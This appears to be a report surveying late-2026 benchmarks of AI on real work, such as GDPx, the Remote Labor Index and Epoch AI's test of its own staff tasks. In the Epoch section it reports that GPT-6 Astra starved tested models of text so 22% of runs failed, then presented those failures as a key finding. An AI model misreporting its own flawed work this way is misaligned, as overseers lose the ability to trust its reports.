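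Two other tests are closer to ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's result with the one a paid professional delivered. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in 11 valuable fields. In one task, a private equity fund is buying most of a snack company, and the AI has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. The figures for both tests come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

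| Test | What counts as success | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, December 2025 | Work at least as good as a professional's on a well-specified task | 70.9% of comparisons |
| Remote Labor Index, 2026 | Work at least as good as a professional's on a whole freelance project | 16.1% of projects |
| GDPx, early November 2026 | Completing a long assignment in a simulated workplace | 12% |

The models tested on GDPx were almost a year newer than GPT-5.2, so weaker AI cannot explain the lower score. The tasks are harder, mainly because they are longer and the AI has to find out more for itself. But the results are improving quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months.

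### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the jobs of its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

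That does not put AI 65% of the way to doing the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, although it had plenty of examples to follow.

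Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

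The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This helps explain why the methods that succeed in mathematics do not transfer easily, since generating 5,000 articles is of little use if the model cannot tell which is best.

The test is small, and passing it depends partly on knowing how Epoch likes things done, so a skilled newcomer might fail some of it too. The choice of tasks also favours people, who will keep coming out ahead if tasks are dropped as soon as AI can do them. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

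### Tasks where people still lead

Physical work is mostly missing from these tests. It depends partly on strength, but planning a movement and adjusting it when something slips are cognitive tasks. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A gain that large between successive versions suggests that AI's weakness at these tasks is a stage of development rather than a limit. Progress may be slower with real robots, which can't fail a million times without damage and have to work with whatever objects are around them.

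The evidence on long projects is mixed. Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself as subagents and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He also finds that from June to October, the length of tasks OpenAI's systems can complete reliably grew far more slowly than prominent forecasts implied.

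Both can be true, because an operating system gives constant feedback. If the keyboard code is wrong, the keyboard does not work. In a research project, a bad decision in the first week may go unnoticed until the end. The lack of checks along the way therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the length of the project. Naam's own figures also show that growth slows but continues.

AI also has trouble with everyday errands that most adults can manage. On ShellBench, a test with realistic emails, calendars and receipts, leading agents failed more than a third of the time, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. In 79.5% of attempts at one task, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. A model that succeeds on one run and fails on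 the next can do the task, but not reliably. Better software around the model can make it somewhat more reliable. One Meta model scored 56% in one software environment and 38.1% in another.

Choosing what matters is a better candidate for a lasting human lead, because nobody can tell soon afterwards whether most such choices were right. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. On Epoch's tasks it scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had in October, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 had about a month earlier, if the two rounds are comparable. Greater ability elsewhere evidently does not guarantee better judgement. But a general limit on AI would hold every developer's models at about the same level, and these results do not show that.

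With larger choices, such as which scientific theory to spend a career on, people may not find out for decades whether they chose well. This delay slows human learning too, so it does not explain why people should stay ahead permanently. Their present lead may come from experience that nobody has written down, some of which an AI could learn by working alongside them.

Very little is known about how well AI does work that depends on dealing with other people. According to Scale Labs, the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with clients. An AI might be worse than a good manager at calming an angry customer or persuading two departments to cooperate, but these tests don't measure this.

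### How far one system is from being better at everything

To count as better at every cognitive task, a single system would have to at least match the best person on each task, and beat them wherever better performance is possible. It would need the same information and tools as that person, and would have to perform reliably without anyone choosing its approach or correcting its work. It could consist of many copies, as long as the system itself divided up the work, and people could still set its goals.

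The strongest models of late 2026 meet or nearly meet a much lower standard, which is to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work, writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. He points out that this standard leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

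Adding up the achievements of all the models would overstate what any one of them can do. An unreleased OpenAI model solved the ten problems in August, and Claude needed Alpöge's guidance on the Riemann hypothesis. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx, but Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering. The best AI programs are only about as good as professionals at forecasting, and people may still learn an unfamiliar job from fewer examples than AI does.

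Averages also understate the remaining distance, because a system that does everything better than people must beat them on every task. Fable 5.2's result on the worst of Epoch's tasks therefore matters more for this claim than its 82% across them. On GDPx, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law in early November. If good lawyers and analysts can complete the same assignments in the eight hours allowed, those models were far behind people on that work.
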